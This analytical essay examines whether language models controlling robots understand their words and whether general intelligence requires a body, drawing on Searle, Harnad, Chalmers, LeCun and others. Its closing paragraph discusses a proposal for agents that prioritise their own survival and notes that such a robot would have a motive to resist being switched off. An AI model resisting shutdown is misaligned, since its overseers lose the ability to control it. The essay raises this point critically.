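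This answer works less well for a robot. Nobody can memorise a camera, an arm or the kettle on the counter, so the system always includes something outside the person. Searle simply denies that the person and the robot together understand. He also observes that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" that understanding takes more than handling symbols, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. Supporters of robots lose little by accepting this, because they can still claim that a program with the right causal connections understands. The fact that the person inside doesn't understand doesn't refute that claim, just as the fact that a single brain cell doesn't understand doesn't show that people understand nothing.

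Searle holds that understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain. Other materials might have the same powers, just as some chemical other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But Searle doesn't identify the powers, so nobody can check a robot for them. Performance can't be the test, because in Searle's argument the Chinese room gives perfect answers and still understands nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on Ember-0 is therefore no evidence against Searle. For the same reason, the argument can't show that a robot will fail at any task. Morris and colleagues define general intelligence by performance, and under that definition a robot could have it without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

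### Building words up from the senses

Stevan Harnad, who also proposed the Total Turing Test, accepted Searle's conclusion about pure symbol systems and asked what they lack. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language with nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese symbols, so the learner goes round and round without finding out what any of them is about. The reasoning can be put like this:

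1. A pure symbol system handles its symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Definitions made of symbols lead only to more symbols.
3. So if a system's symbols are to have a meaning of their own, and not one borrowed from human readers, something other than symbols must connect them to the world.

Definitions may give some words at least part of their meaning. The meaning of "and" may be entirely a matter of how it is used in inferences, and much of the meaning of "larger" lies in the comparisons it allows. It is far less plausible that the meaning of "kettle" can be explained in this way.

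Harnad's solution starts with two kinds of representation formed from the senses. An iconic representation is an internal copy of the shape that an object projects onto the eye. A person can tell two horses apart by comparing these copies, without knowing what a horse is. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, so a name attached to it picks out horses. Once "horse" and "stripes" are tied to such representations, a person can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise the first one they see. Harnad expected people to build up the rest of the language in the same way. Neural networks seemed a natural way to find the features, because they could learn from images with feedback about the right names.

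Training a model on pictures and text is much like these lessons. Harnad also proposed a behavioural test of whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Astra does well on part of this test, since it nearly always picked up the right object on RoboColiseum.

The language models that control robots typically learn language first and get a camera and an arm later. Harnad rejects the idea that a ready-made symbol system need only be "hooked up to peripheral devices", and argues that the only route from sense to symbols runs "from the ground up". Read strictly, his argument implies that adding a camera and an arm does not give meaning to the words of the robots of 2026. On a looser reading, it would be enough that the model's use of the word "kettle" now depends on what kettles look like, whichever it learned first. One might test that by unplugging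 the camera to see whether the model still writes about kettles as before. It probably would, but so would a person who went blind. This suggests that the order of learning matters after all, and that a text-first model learned in the wrong order.

On Harnad's account, connecting a language model to a robot doesn't give its words meaning if the weights stay fixed, because a category is linked to its objects by internal changes that build up over a history of dealing with them. A day of work in a kitchen changes the robot's notes but not the model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) does change as it trains on robot data, so it comes closer to meeting Harnad's condition, although it can express far less in words.

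The grounding would also be better for some words than for others. In Zhang and colleagues' harness, Astra received images and joint angles but no readings of heat or pressure. The meaning of "red" could be based on something the system senses, while the meaning of "hot" would have to be built from visible signs such as steam. Harnad admits that even a system with the full human range of abilities might lack subjective meaning, though he thinks no test could come closer to detecting it than a test of those abilities.

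### Missing information and missing meaning

Engineers use "grounding" in a more ordinary sense. Ahn and colleagues use the word in the title of their paper on SayCan and describe the robot's skills and value functions as the language model's "hands and eyes". The model was ungrounded in this sense because it lacked information about the kitchen, which the value functions supplied. The compass and cursor in Anthropic's tests met a similar need.

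A speaker can lack information about a scene and still understand the words they use to describe it. Someone talking a friend through restarting a boiler over the phone can't see the boiler, but the word "boiler" still means something to them. A thermostat has excellent information about a room's temperature, yet hardly anyone thinks it understands heat. A video link would help the person on the phone, but a better thermometer would not make the thermostat understand heat, and more sensor data would only give Searle's clerk another column of figures. Better sensors can therefore fully answer the engineer's complaint about missing information without answering the philosopher's complaint about meaning.

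Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) considers what changes when a model becomes part of a system that acts. Shanahan separates the bare model, which calculates which words are likely to come next, from the larger system around it. The bare model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but it is only a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda. The case against belief in the bare model is roughly this:

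1. To have beliefs about the world, a system must be able to revise them in the light of evidence from the world.
2. A bare language model has no access to the world.
3. So a bare language model has no beliefs about the world.

The conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a robot, which has access to the world. Shanahan holds that whether it applies depends on how the system is designed. Adding pictures isn't enough if the model has only learned which words go with which images, since it may say "dog" because there is a kennel in the photograph. SayCan goes further because its descriptions of actions link what the robot perceives to what it does, and Shanahan grants that one could therefore call them grounded. In Harnad's sense, though, the model's symbols are grounded only "indirectly and parasitically", through the people who wrote the training text.

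Shanahan advises caution about SayCan for two further reasons. The robot could perform only a handful of simple actions in a carefully controlled environment, and its language model learned from text alone, while people learn to speak from other speakers as they do things together in a shared world.

The limit on actions has loosened a great deal since 2022. When Zhang and colleagues secretly reversed the coordinate axes, Astra noted in one attempt that it had confused forward and back, and then succeeded. Evidence from the world had corrected a false assumption, and Shanahan requires a believer to be capable of this kind of correction. The correction depended on the camera and the harness as well as the model, so the belief, if it was one, belonged to the whole system. Searle would call this the systems reply again and reject it. Someone more sympathetic to robots might ask why it matters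 how a system learned to talk, once it can revise what it says. Shanahan answers that our ordinary talk of belief rests on a common evolutionary heritage and a shared way of life. That justifies caution about the word "belief", but it doesn't show that the robot lacks anything it needs for a practical task such as making coffee.

### Reference without a body

Some philosophers think a language model's words can be about things even if the model has never had a camera. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five things people call grounding and argue that only one matters here, referential grounding, which is whatever makes a representation about something in the world. They say Harnad's remedy doesn't supply it, because linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog inside the same system doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs.

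Their explanation comes from theories of representation in biology. Certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges because they respond to edges and because evolution kept them for doing so. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has made a mistake, whether or not anyone is there to interpret it. Applied to language models, the argument is:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information.
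2. Language models have states that carry information about the world, by way of the people who wrote the training text.
3. Training for factual accuracy keeps the states that help a model produce true answers.
4. So some of a language model's states, and the words they help to produce, refer to things in the world.

The indirect route is familiar from human language. Few people have ever been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to the uranium itself.

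A body is therefore not necessary for reference, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it isn't sufficient either. SayCan's language model was never trained on the success or failure of the robot's actions, so the robot's handling of sponges added nothing to the meaning of the model's word "sponge". In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a model "bolted onto a robotic body" gains no new ability to refer just because another part of the system moves about. This describes any model with fixed weights that controls a robot over an API. They allow that a model may temporarily gain this ability from examples in its input, and Astra's corrections after a failed grip might qualify.

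They see more promise in VLAs such as Google's and Physical Intelligence's, since training keeps some of a VLA's states because they help it choose movements that succeed. In a robot that combines π0.5 with Astra, π0.5's state for a cup would then get its content from recorded movements of cups. Astra's would get its content mostly from what people have written and photographed, unless OpenAI also trained it on robot data, as Wang Qian believes it did. The two states need not match each other or any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a system with such an unusual history may categorize the world in its own way.

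The definition of reference is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly Astra's weights, the copy would control a robot just as well as Astra does. But under this definition its words would refer to nothing, because no training had selected its states. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this result for a similar case. Anyone who thinks meaning depends on what a system can do now will see this result as a reason to reject the definition.

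The claim about accuracy is also open to question, because human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Training might therefore select states that track people's opinions about boilers instead of the boilers themselves. Another philosopher, Grindrod, objects that fine-tuning is a minor adjustment to an already impressive model, so it can hardly be what gives the model's words meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states mean anything doesn't depend on how well it performs, since even very simple animals have states that represent things.

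That answer sets a low bar for reference. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, points out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until their states guide successful behaviour, so such a controller might also refer to the angle of a robot's elbow. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their conclusion achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the right target but thinks the problem remains unsolved. If training on text can already make a model's words refer, the model doesn't need a body for that, which removes one argument for building robots. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) likewise holds that a purely digital agent can have grounding.

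### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers asks whether a system could think with no senses at all. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, finds one line of reasoning behind many criticisms of language models:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses, or at least having had them once.
3. So language models don't genuinely think.

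Robot builders respond to the objection that language models have no senses by adding sensors, while Chalmers mainly disputes that thought requires senses. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, who sees nothing and cannot feel even his own limbs, yet knows that he exists. Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or mental images. It might begin with arithmetic, judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. We can conceive of such a being without contradiction, so Chalmers concludes that it is possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't.

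Chalmers considers several possible reasons. One is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and most of the evidence on abstract concepts in people goes against it. Similar theories hold that all thought involves the body or the surroundings, and Chalmers thinks they too are convincing only for some thoughts.

The argument's weak point is the step from conceivable to possible. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen because they didn't know what water was, and we may be in the same position about thought. Chalmers acknowledges that a discovery about the nature of thinking could overturn his conclusion. He aims to show that a lack of senses doesn't by itself rule out thought in language models, and doesn't claim that they think.

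For a robot that makes coffee, the limits of a pure thinker, which has no senses or body, matter more than its ability to reason about prime numbers. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or what it is to walk or dance. If it could read and write, it could learn many more concepts from other people and think about water or Barack Obama. But it would still know colours only as a colour-blind scientist does, who can use the words correctly and knows how the colours are related. Senses and a body might therefore complete concepts that text leaves partial, such as "hot", "heavy" and "slippery", which a kitchen robot needs constantly.

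Chalmers doubts that completing a model's concepts through the senses would improve its answers. The text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4 got very similar results on standardised exams. He expects that a powerful text-only model would do as well as one that received pictures, provided it was given everything in them as written descriptions. The best test of a body's value would compare a model that has bodily experience with a copy that has the same information in another form. On Chalmers's view, the two should perform almost equally well.

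That prediction depends on getting the same information into words. This may be feasible for a photograph, although the newer Claude models did slightly worse in Anthropic's robot tests with written descriptions than with the camera images. Hardly anyone has recorded the information that touch provides. By handling objects, a robot could therefore learn something that no existing text contains, and the benefit would come from the extra data, whether or not sensors and a body give the model's words meaning.

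Chalmers ends by pointing out that an image file and a text description both reach the model as strings of numbers, which it processes in much the same way. When Searle imagined his room inside a robot, he concluded from this similarity that camera signals bring no understanding. Chalmers tentatively leans the other way, suggesting that if a text-only model handles written versions of images well enough, its reading might count as a sort of sensing.

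### What models know about colour, space and touch

Experiments can show how much a model can learn about the senses from text, but not whether its words have meaning in Searle's sense. Ellie Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) considers whether grounding matters when language models are used to explain human behaviour. If the concepts of a text-only model and a grounded one don't measurably differ, there is little reason to think it does. If they do differ, data from people should decide which model is better.

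Text contains a lot of information about colour and space. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few colour words with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows (red is 255, 0, 0), and then asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3, the largest model in the test, did well, so it must have picked up from text roughly how colours relate to one another. Patel and Pavlick also drew small grid worlds in text characters and taught the models a few directions, such as "left". GPT-3 could apply what it had learned to new grids, even after the researchers had rotated them, but smaller models could not. Liétard and colleagues found that models could place cities and countries on the map better than chance, and that larger models did better.

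These results fit Chalmers's view that a system without senses can know the structure of what others sense. They don't settle whether such a system has the full concept. The examples in the prompt also helped by giving the model a few fixed points from which to work out the rest.

Models do worse when they have to judge how strongly a word is connected with the senses and the body. Psychologists collect such judgements by asking people to rate words on a scale, for instance from 0 to 5. Researchers can give a language model nearly the same instructions and compare its ratings with the human ones. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reviews this work and cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* as evidence that models may struggle with such ratings when each word appears on its own. One would expect this if text leaves out part of what people learn by seeing, tasting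 and grasping. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, value the study mainly for what it can reveal about people, since a model lets researchers separate what language contributes to a concept from what the senses contribute.

A later result weakens the case that the models need a body. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the human ratings, and the models became substantially better at the task, although this training gave them no experience of smelling or gripping anything. It may have reorganised what the models had already learned about the words, or it may only have taught them how people fill in such questionnaires.

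## Whether general intelligence needs a body, and what the pairing would still lack

Even if a language model's words have meaning without a body, the model might still need one to become generally intelligent. The question is mainly whether a system that has never moved or touched anything could learn to do the range of things people can do. If it couldn't, connecting language models to robots might supply one thing that general intelligence requires, but the combination could still lack others.

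### The case for a body

Long before large language models existed, Rodney Brooks, who doubts that robots can learn touch from videos, argued that intelligence needs a body. Most AI research at the time rested on the symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence is the manipulation of symbols and that the senses need only deliver those symbols to a central reasoning program. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, so it must be connected to that world through sensors and motors. Brooks thought such a system would hardly need an internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model" and a robot can look again.

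Brooks's robot Allen had three layers of simple behaviour. The lowest kept it away from obstacles by treating every sonar echo as a force pushing it back. The second made it set off in a random direction about every ten seconds, and the third made it head for distant places. The program had no map of the room, yet Allen moved around without hitting things and scurried away when someone approached. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks described this approach as having more in common with biology than with what people usually call AI.

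Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. The abilities to move, sense and survive therefore took nearly all of that time to evolve. Brooks inferred that these abilities are the hard part, and that language and reason are "rather simple" once an animal has them. He rejected the opposite reading, that symbols were the crucial invention and engineers can start with them, because the mobile robots of his day that relied on symbols performed worse than his own.

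Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Brooks recently published a paper on embodied intelligence that he wrote in 2011 for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. In publishing it, Brooks remarked that embodied AI "is having its moment in the sun right now".

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) aim their argument at language models. They say that even abstract planning depends on physical facts, since nobody can plan a feasible route for a robot without considering its height and how much weight the floor can bear. They also think a sentence leaves out most of what it describes. The answer to "Can I eat this banana?" may depend on who owns the banana, whether the person asking has an allergy and whether it is made of wax. Even if the only issue is ripeness, any answer ultimately relies on people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm.

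This last example also supports their opponents' view, because it shows that someone needed a body, but not that the model does. A language model can read what people wrote after eating bananas and benefit from their experience without having a mouth.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that because no agreed test for AGI exists, recognizing it will depend on a consensus among experts. They expect most careful researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI has operated a robot for a long time in uncontrolled real-world conditions. They may be right about what would persuade people, but this wouldn't make a body essential to general intelligence, since a system could be generally intelligent before anyone gave it a robot. The 2026 results don't meet their standard because the Joint Research Team limited most of its trials on physical robots to an hour.

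In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) say an embodied system needs perception, action, memory and learning, where learning means turning experience into new knowledge and abilities. They expect language models to be one component of such a system, somewhat like a baby's innate abilities. Their main evidence that action matters is Held and Hein's (1963) experiment with two kittens and a carousel. One kitten controlled the carousel's movement while the other could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally.

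A robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra has perception and action, and the harness gives it a kind of memory. Learning is the doubtful component, because the model's weights stay fixed. Paolo and colleagues wrote that language models were static and could not evolve with experience. Robots partly made up for this in 2026 by building up libraries of notes and programs.

Their definition of a body is very broad, though. They count an intelligent router in a telecommunications network as embodied, because it senses traffic, acts on it and adapts. They regard the systems that choose posts for social media users as closer to embodiment than language models are, because those systems pursue a goal and learn from the people they interact with. If a router has a body in this sense, general intelligence may need continual interaction with something, but it doesn't need arms or legs.

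### The view from China

The idea that AGI will be reached through robots has much more official support in China than in the West. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces how it spread. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published a plan for general AI that listed embodied intelligence among the new paths to explore. In October 2024 a guide from China's National Library of Standards divided embodied intelligence into stages, the last of which was AGI. In March 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time, and that October a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee named it as a target for faster development.

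Beijing's programme for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 embodied robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Eight leading universities have announced plans to offer embodied intelligence as a degree subject.

Hannas and colleagues also collect statements from Chinese scientists. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call large models' lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the way to AGI. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo proposes almost exactly the combination this report examines, saying that a language model "can serve as the brain of the robot". Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names embodied models as one of three paths, alongside large models trained on data and emulation of the brain.

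These statements show what influential people believe, many of whom work on embodied AI. The funding isn't good evidence that general intelligence needs a body either, because China would have industrial reasons to build robots anyway. Hannas and colleagues warn that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI" and may simply produce more useful robots. They contrast China's approach with the American and European focus on scaling up language models. But less than a year after their study, an American language model outranked the trained robot policies on RoboDojo, so the contrast was less sharp than it seemed.

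### The case that a body isn't necessary

Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California argue the opposite in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, so the router's software does not count as embodied. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They try to show that a digital agent could have all four.

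Language models already predict text extremely well. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what changes, but any environment with consistent rules will do. To learn, it must tell better outcomes from worse ones and work out how to reach the better ones, as programs have done in chess and Go. Motivation requires a goal, which a person can provide, and a way to measure progress towards it. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent told to earn a set amount of money online. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what they earn, and shifts its effort to whatever pays best.

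The argument depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan admit that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. Anyone who accepts Steve Wozniak's coffee test would disagree. Ma and Narayanan's imagined agent can also ask a cooperative person to do things for it, such as getting past checks meant to block bots, so it has some use of a human body. They think a body is unnecessary in principle, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first through embodiment, because the physical world already provides a rich and consistent environment that would be very hard to build in software.

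#### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 games are a good test of whether an agent can learn cause and effect without a body, because the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it keeps, and 99.9 per cent in a second harness that preserves its reasoning between requests.

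With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at the low reasoning setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the second harness, it never fell below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning switched off. The difference between the harnesses' scores has nothing to do with bodies. Much of what Astra lacked with the standard harness was therefore a good way to keep its earlier work, which fits Paolo and colleagues' emphasis on memory.

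With the second harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who had completed that level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people even when it solved a game, because it would have to explore more. The people came from a group of about 500 members of the public, not expert players. So an agent with no body can learn an unfamiliar system by acting on it, and can do so from less experience than an ordinary person needs. This is evidence against the view that learning about causes requires a physical body.

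Someone who thinks intelligence requires a body could reply that Astra had one, since it acted in the game and observed the consequences. Paolo and colleagues' definition would allow this. But if moving coloured shapes on a grid counts as having a body, an AI system doesn't need a robot to have one.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. The games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect) and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra didn't. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Taken literally, that includes learning to load a washing machine, which grid games don't test.

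#### Mathematics

AI systems without bodies also solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. In November they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Together with ARC-AGI-3, this refutes the claim that a system can reach a high level of abstract reasoning only after learning to move and sense. It also counts against one half of Brooks's argument from evolution, because engineers built systems that could reason before they built machines that had mastered movement. They were able to start with symbols, though they used neural networks and vast amounts of text instead of the hand-written rules that Brooks was attacking.

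The other half, Brooks's claim that moving around in a changing world is harder than reasoning, has held up well. In the same month as the proof, no model that Artificial Analysis tested could get clothes into a washing machine.

These results also don't rule out a weaker claim, that intelligence needs a body somewhere in its history. Language models learned from text that people with bodies wrote, and much of mathematics may have grown out of counting things and measuring land. This claim is hard to refute, but it gives no reason to build robots, because the models already draw on people's physical experience through text. The results don't show that learning from text is enough for physical work either, since hardly anyone has described in writing how it feels to pull on a stuck drawer.

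### What would still be missing

Even if a body matters for general intelligence, at least when the definition includes housework, some researchers think that a language model connected to a robot would still be the wrong kind of system. Others complain about failures that may only show that the technology is young. If the robot is merely unreliable, its success rate should keep rising as language models improve, whereas a flaw in the kind of design should cause some particular failure to persist, however good the language model becomes, until engineers change the design.

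#### Learning to move before learning to talk

Boyuan Chen, a roboticist at Duke University, has doubts about robots that developers train first and put into the world later, according to Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Can Intelligence Be Separated From the Body?* In 2023 Chen pointed out that babies pick up objects long before they speak, and that evolution shaped minds together with bodies over millions of years, as Jordan News' *Can intelligence be separated from the body?* reports. By contrast, a robot running on a language model had its mind "built entirely on language" and got a body afterwards, so it lacked a deep connection between theory and the physical world. Joshua Bongard of the University of Vermont agreed, saying that "slapping a body onto a brain" isn't embodied intelligence, which has to push against the world and observe it pushing back.

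If Chen is right, robots whose models learned language first should go on making elementary physical mistakes, and a system that learned to see, move and talk at the same time should avoid them. Astra kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn, which is the sort of mistake Chen would expect. But the success rate on Ember-0 more than doubled in two months, even though the newer model still learned language before it controlled the robot's arms, so these mistakes look more like unreliability than a fixed limit.

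Neither fact is a direct test of the claim. The trained policies that Astra beat on RoboLab included π0.5, which was also built on a model first trained on text and images. A fair test would need a large system that learned movement from the start, and the 2026 comparisons included none.

The kittens seem to support Chen, since seeing without acting wasn't enough for the passive one. But that kitten lacked a link between its own movements and the changes in what it saw. Robot logs record this link, and a developer can add them to a model's training at any time. Kittens' vision can develop normally only during a limited period early in life, and nobody has shown that large neural networks have a similar period. Late training can damage what a model has already learned, though developers can apparently avoid much of that damage.

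Bongard's demand is easier to meet than Chen's. A robot that notices its gripper moving the wrong way and corrects it has observed the world pushing back. If its model's weights are fixed, however, the robot keeps what it learned only in its notes. Chen's objection is to the kind of system itself, and it remains an untested hypothesis.

#### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of image recognition, thinks the missing part is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen in the physical world after an agent takes a given action. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that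 most real-world events are far harder to predict (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

LeCun supports this with some arithmetic, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, sets out. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens. At about three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly two megabytes a second to the brain:

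16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text. Children who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent without any of those 115 terabytes, though they have touch and movement, so this is not evidence against the need for a body. LeCun's conclusion is also only about text, while the models that now control robots train on images too, so even if he is right, his conclusion has little bearing on Astra.

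His predictions are more useful because they can be proved wrong. *الذكاء الاصطناعي 'ليس ذكياً' ، فما هو التالي في الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (موريس, 2026), an Arabic version of a BBC article from July, reports his prediction that models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will never cope with complicated real-world situations such as a robot doing housework. In Seoul he also said that no robot can yet do a task without any training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

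The remark about robots was already out of date, at least for simple tasks. A month earlier, Astra had handled objects on RoboDojo without demonstrations, though it usually failed and may have had robot data in its training. The prediction about housework has held up better so far, as November's humanoid tests with dishes and laundry showed. But models have improved so quickly at these tasks that "never" seems too strong. GPT-6.2 Astra has already unfolded a T-shirt, even though cloth should be especially difficult to handle without a good physical model.

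A defender of language models can also point to ARC-AGI-3, where Astra wrote its own working model of each game. In one maze with guards, with software tools available, it wrote a program to predict their patrols and another to check its predictions against what it saw. LeCun could fairly answer that a patrol follows exact rules, while a wet plate doesn't slip the same way twice. Even so, a world model needn't replace the language model. It could be another tool that the model calls before it moves the arm. 杨's article mentions a similar proposal from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who wants AI systems to run simulations with a virtual body and so acquire physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. (Zahavy also thinks that language models can't replace human genius because they don't make creative leaps, which the year's mathematics makes harder to believe.)

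LeCun presents this as an objection to all systems of this kind, but the 2026 results only partly fit it. Failures with dishes and plugs show that current models predict contact badly, but much of the robots' other performance has improved with each better model. LeCun's remedy, world models, doesn't obviously require a robot. Tan and Jaiswal observe that his work on them hardly mentions embodiment as a requirement for human-level AI, and a system could learn a good deal about falling cups from video.

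#### Spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection of labelled photographs helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, also wants AI to model the world but emphasises space. In 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she says that language is one-dimensional while people perceive, plan and act in three dimensions. She traces intelligence back some 500 million years to trilobites that sensed light and began to tell predators from prey. Li has a large stake in being right, since the chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy her company, World Labs, for about $8.2 billion in shares and to make her its chief scientist.

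Whether training teaches a network the structure behind its data matters more than whether the data are one-dimensional, as language is. A computer also stores a photograph or a three-dimensional model of a kitchen as one long string of numbers, and the string still describes the kitchen. Li's own approach is fairly similar to a language model's. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that the company trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional data to generate what comes next from what it has already received. The model can reconstruct a real room from one to a few dozen photographs and show it from new angles, and World Labs hopes that such models will help robots plan their actions. In July the company had also bought SceniX, a robot simulation start-up. 钛媒体's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局* attributes the purchase to the view that models trained on video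 alone aren't consistent enough about space and physics to give a robot useful feedback.

On this view, robots that rely on language models should often misjudge where things are, and better spatial information should help them a great deal. The cursor in Anthropic's tests showed that both are true. But in Wang and colleagues' coding tests, giving Astra the exact state of every object removed only about a quarter of its failures. Li could reply that spatial intelligence includes foreseeing how a scene will change, which a list of positions doesn't provide. But spatial intelligence defined that broadly is hard to distinguish from LeCun's world model.

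This is mostly an objection about reliability. Spatial judgement has improved with newer models, and engineers can add tools for it without changing the basic design. Li says in 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声：请别再说AI会“取代”我们* (2026) that spatial intelligence doesn't necessarily require embodied intelligence, and that people can have embodied intelligence through glasses and headsets as well as robots.

#### Goals of its own

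A robot with excellent senses, a perfect world model and years of practice could still do nothing until someone gave it a task. The purpose of a chess game is clear, but Paolo and colleagues ask why an agent in the open world would do anything at all, or learn anything it hadn't been told to learn. They say that language models don't care about the truth, which is why they make things up and don't seek out valuable new information. The embodied agents they propose would prioritize their own survival and their ties to people, and would learn the value of truth because mistakes could harm them.

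They explain where goals come from using active inference, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent keeps a model of the world, predicts what it will sense, and reduces the difference between what it predicts and what it senses by changing either its model or the world. A robot that expects a charged battery and senses an empty one would go and charge it. But a robot given only this rule could also satisfy it by parking in front of a blank wall, where nothing surprising happens. The designer has to build in expectations that send the robot back to work, and those are very close to goals chosen by someone other than the robot.

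The theory predicts that a robot without its own motivation will neglect whatever its instructions leave out. Astra leaving the fridge door open may be an example, since its instruction was about putting the groceries away. But forgetfulness or poor oversight would explain this equally well, and adding an instruction to leave the kitchen as it was might fix it. The better evidence from 2026 counts against the theory. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra worked out each game's goal from very little feedback and set itself intermediate aims. However, it didn't choose to play, and each game's designer had already decided what counted as winning.

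Ma and Narayanan answer the objection by denying that intelligence requires self-chosen goals. They think a program that cares about nothing and does only what people tell it to could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. They treat the wish to survive as just one long and difficult goal among others. Hendrycks and colleagues and Morris and colleagues likewise define general intelligence by what a system can do, regardless of whether it wants to do it.

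Better success rates will never answer this objection, because a robot could make perfect coffee every morning for ten years and still have no purpose except the one in its instructions. The objection is therefore to the kind of system, and it counts against general intelligence only for people whose definition includes choosing one's own ends. There is also good reason not to adopt the solution Paolo and colleagues propose, since a robot that gives priority to its own continued existence has a motive to resist when its owner wants to switch it off. They expect goals to make embodied agents easier to align with human values, but acknowledge that such agents would still need oversight.
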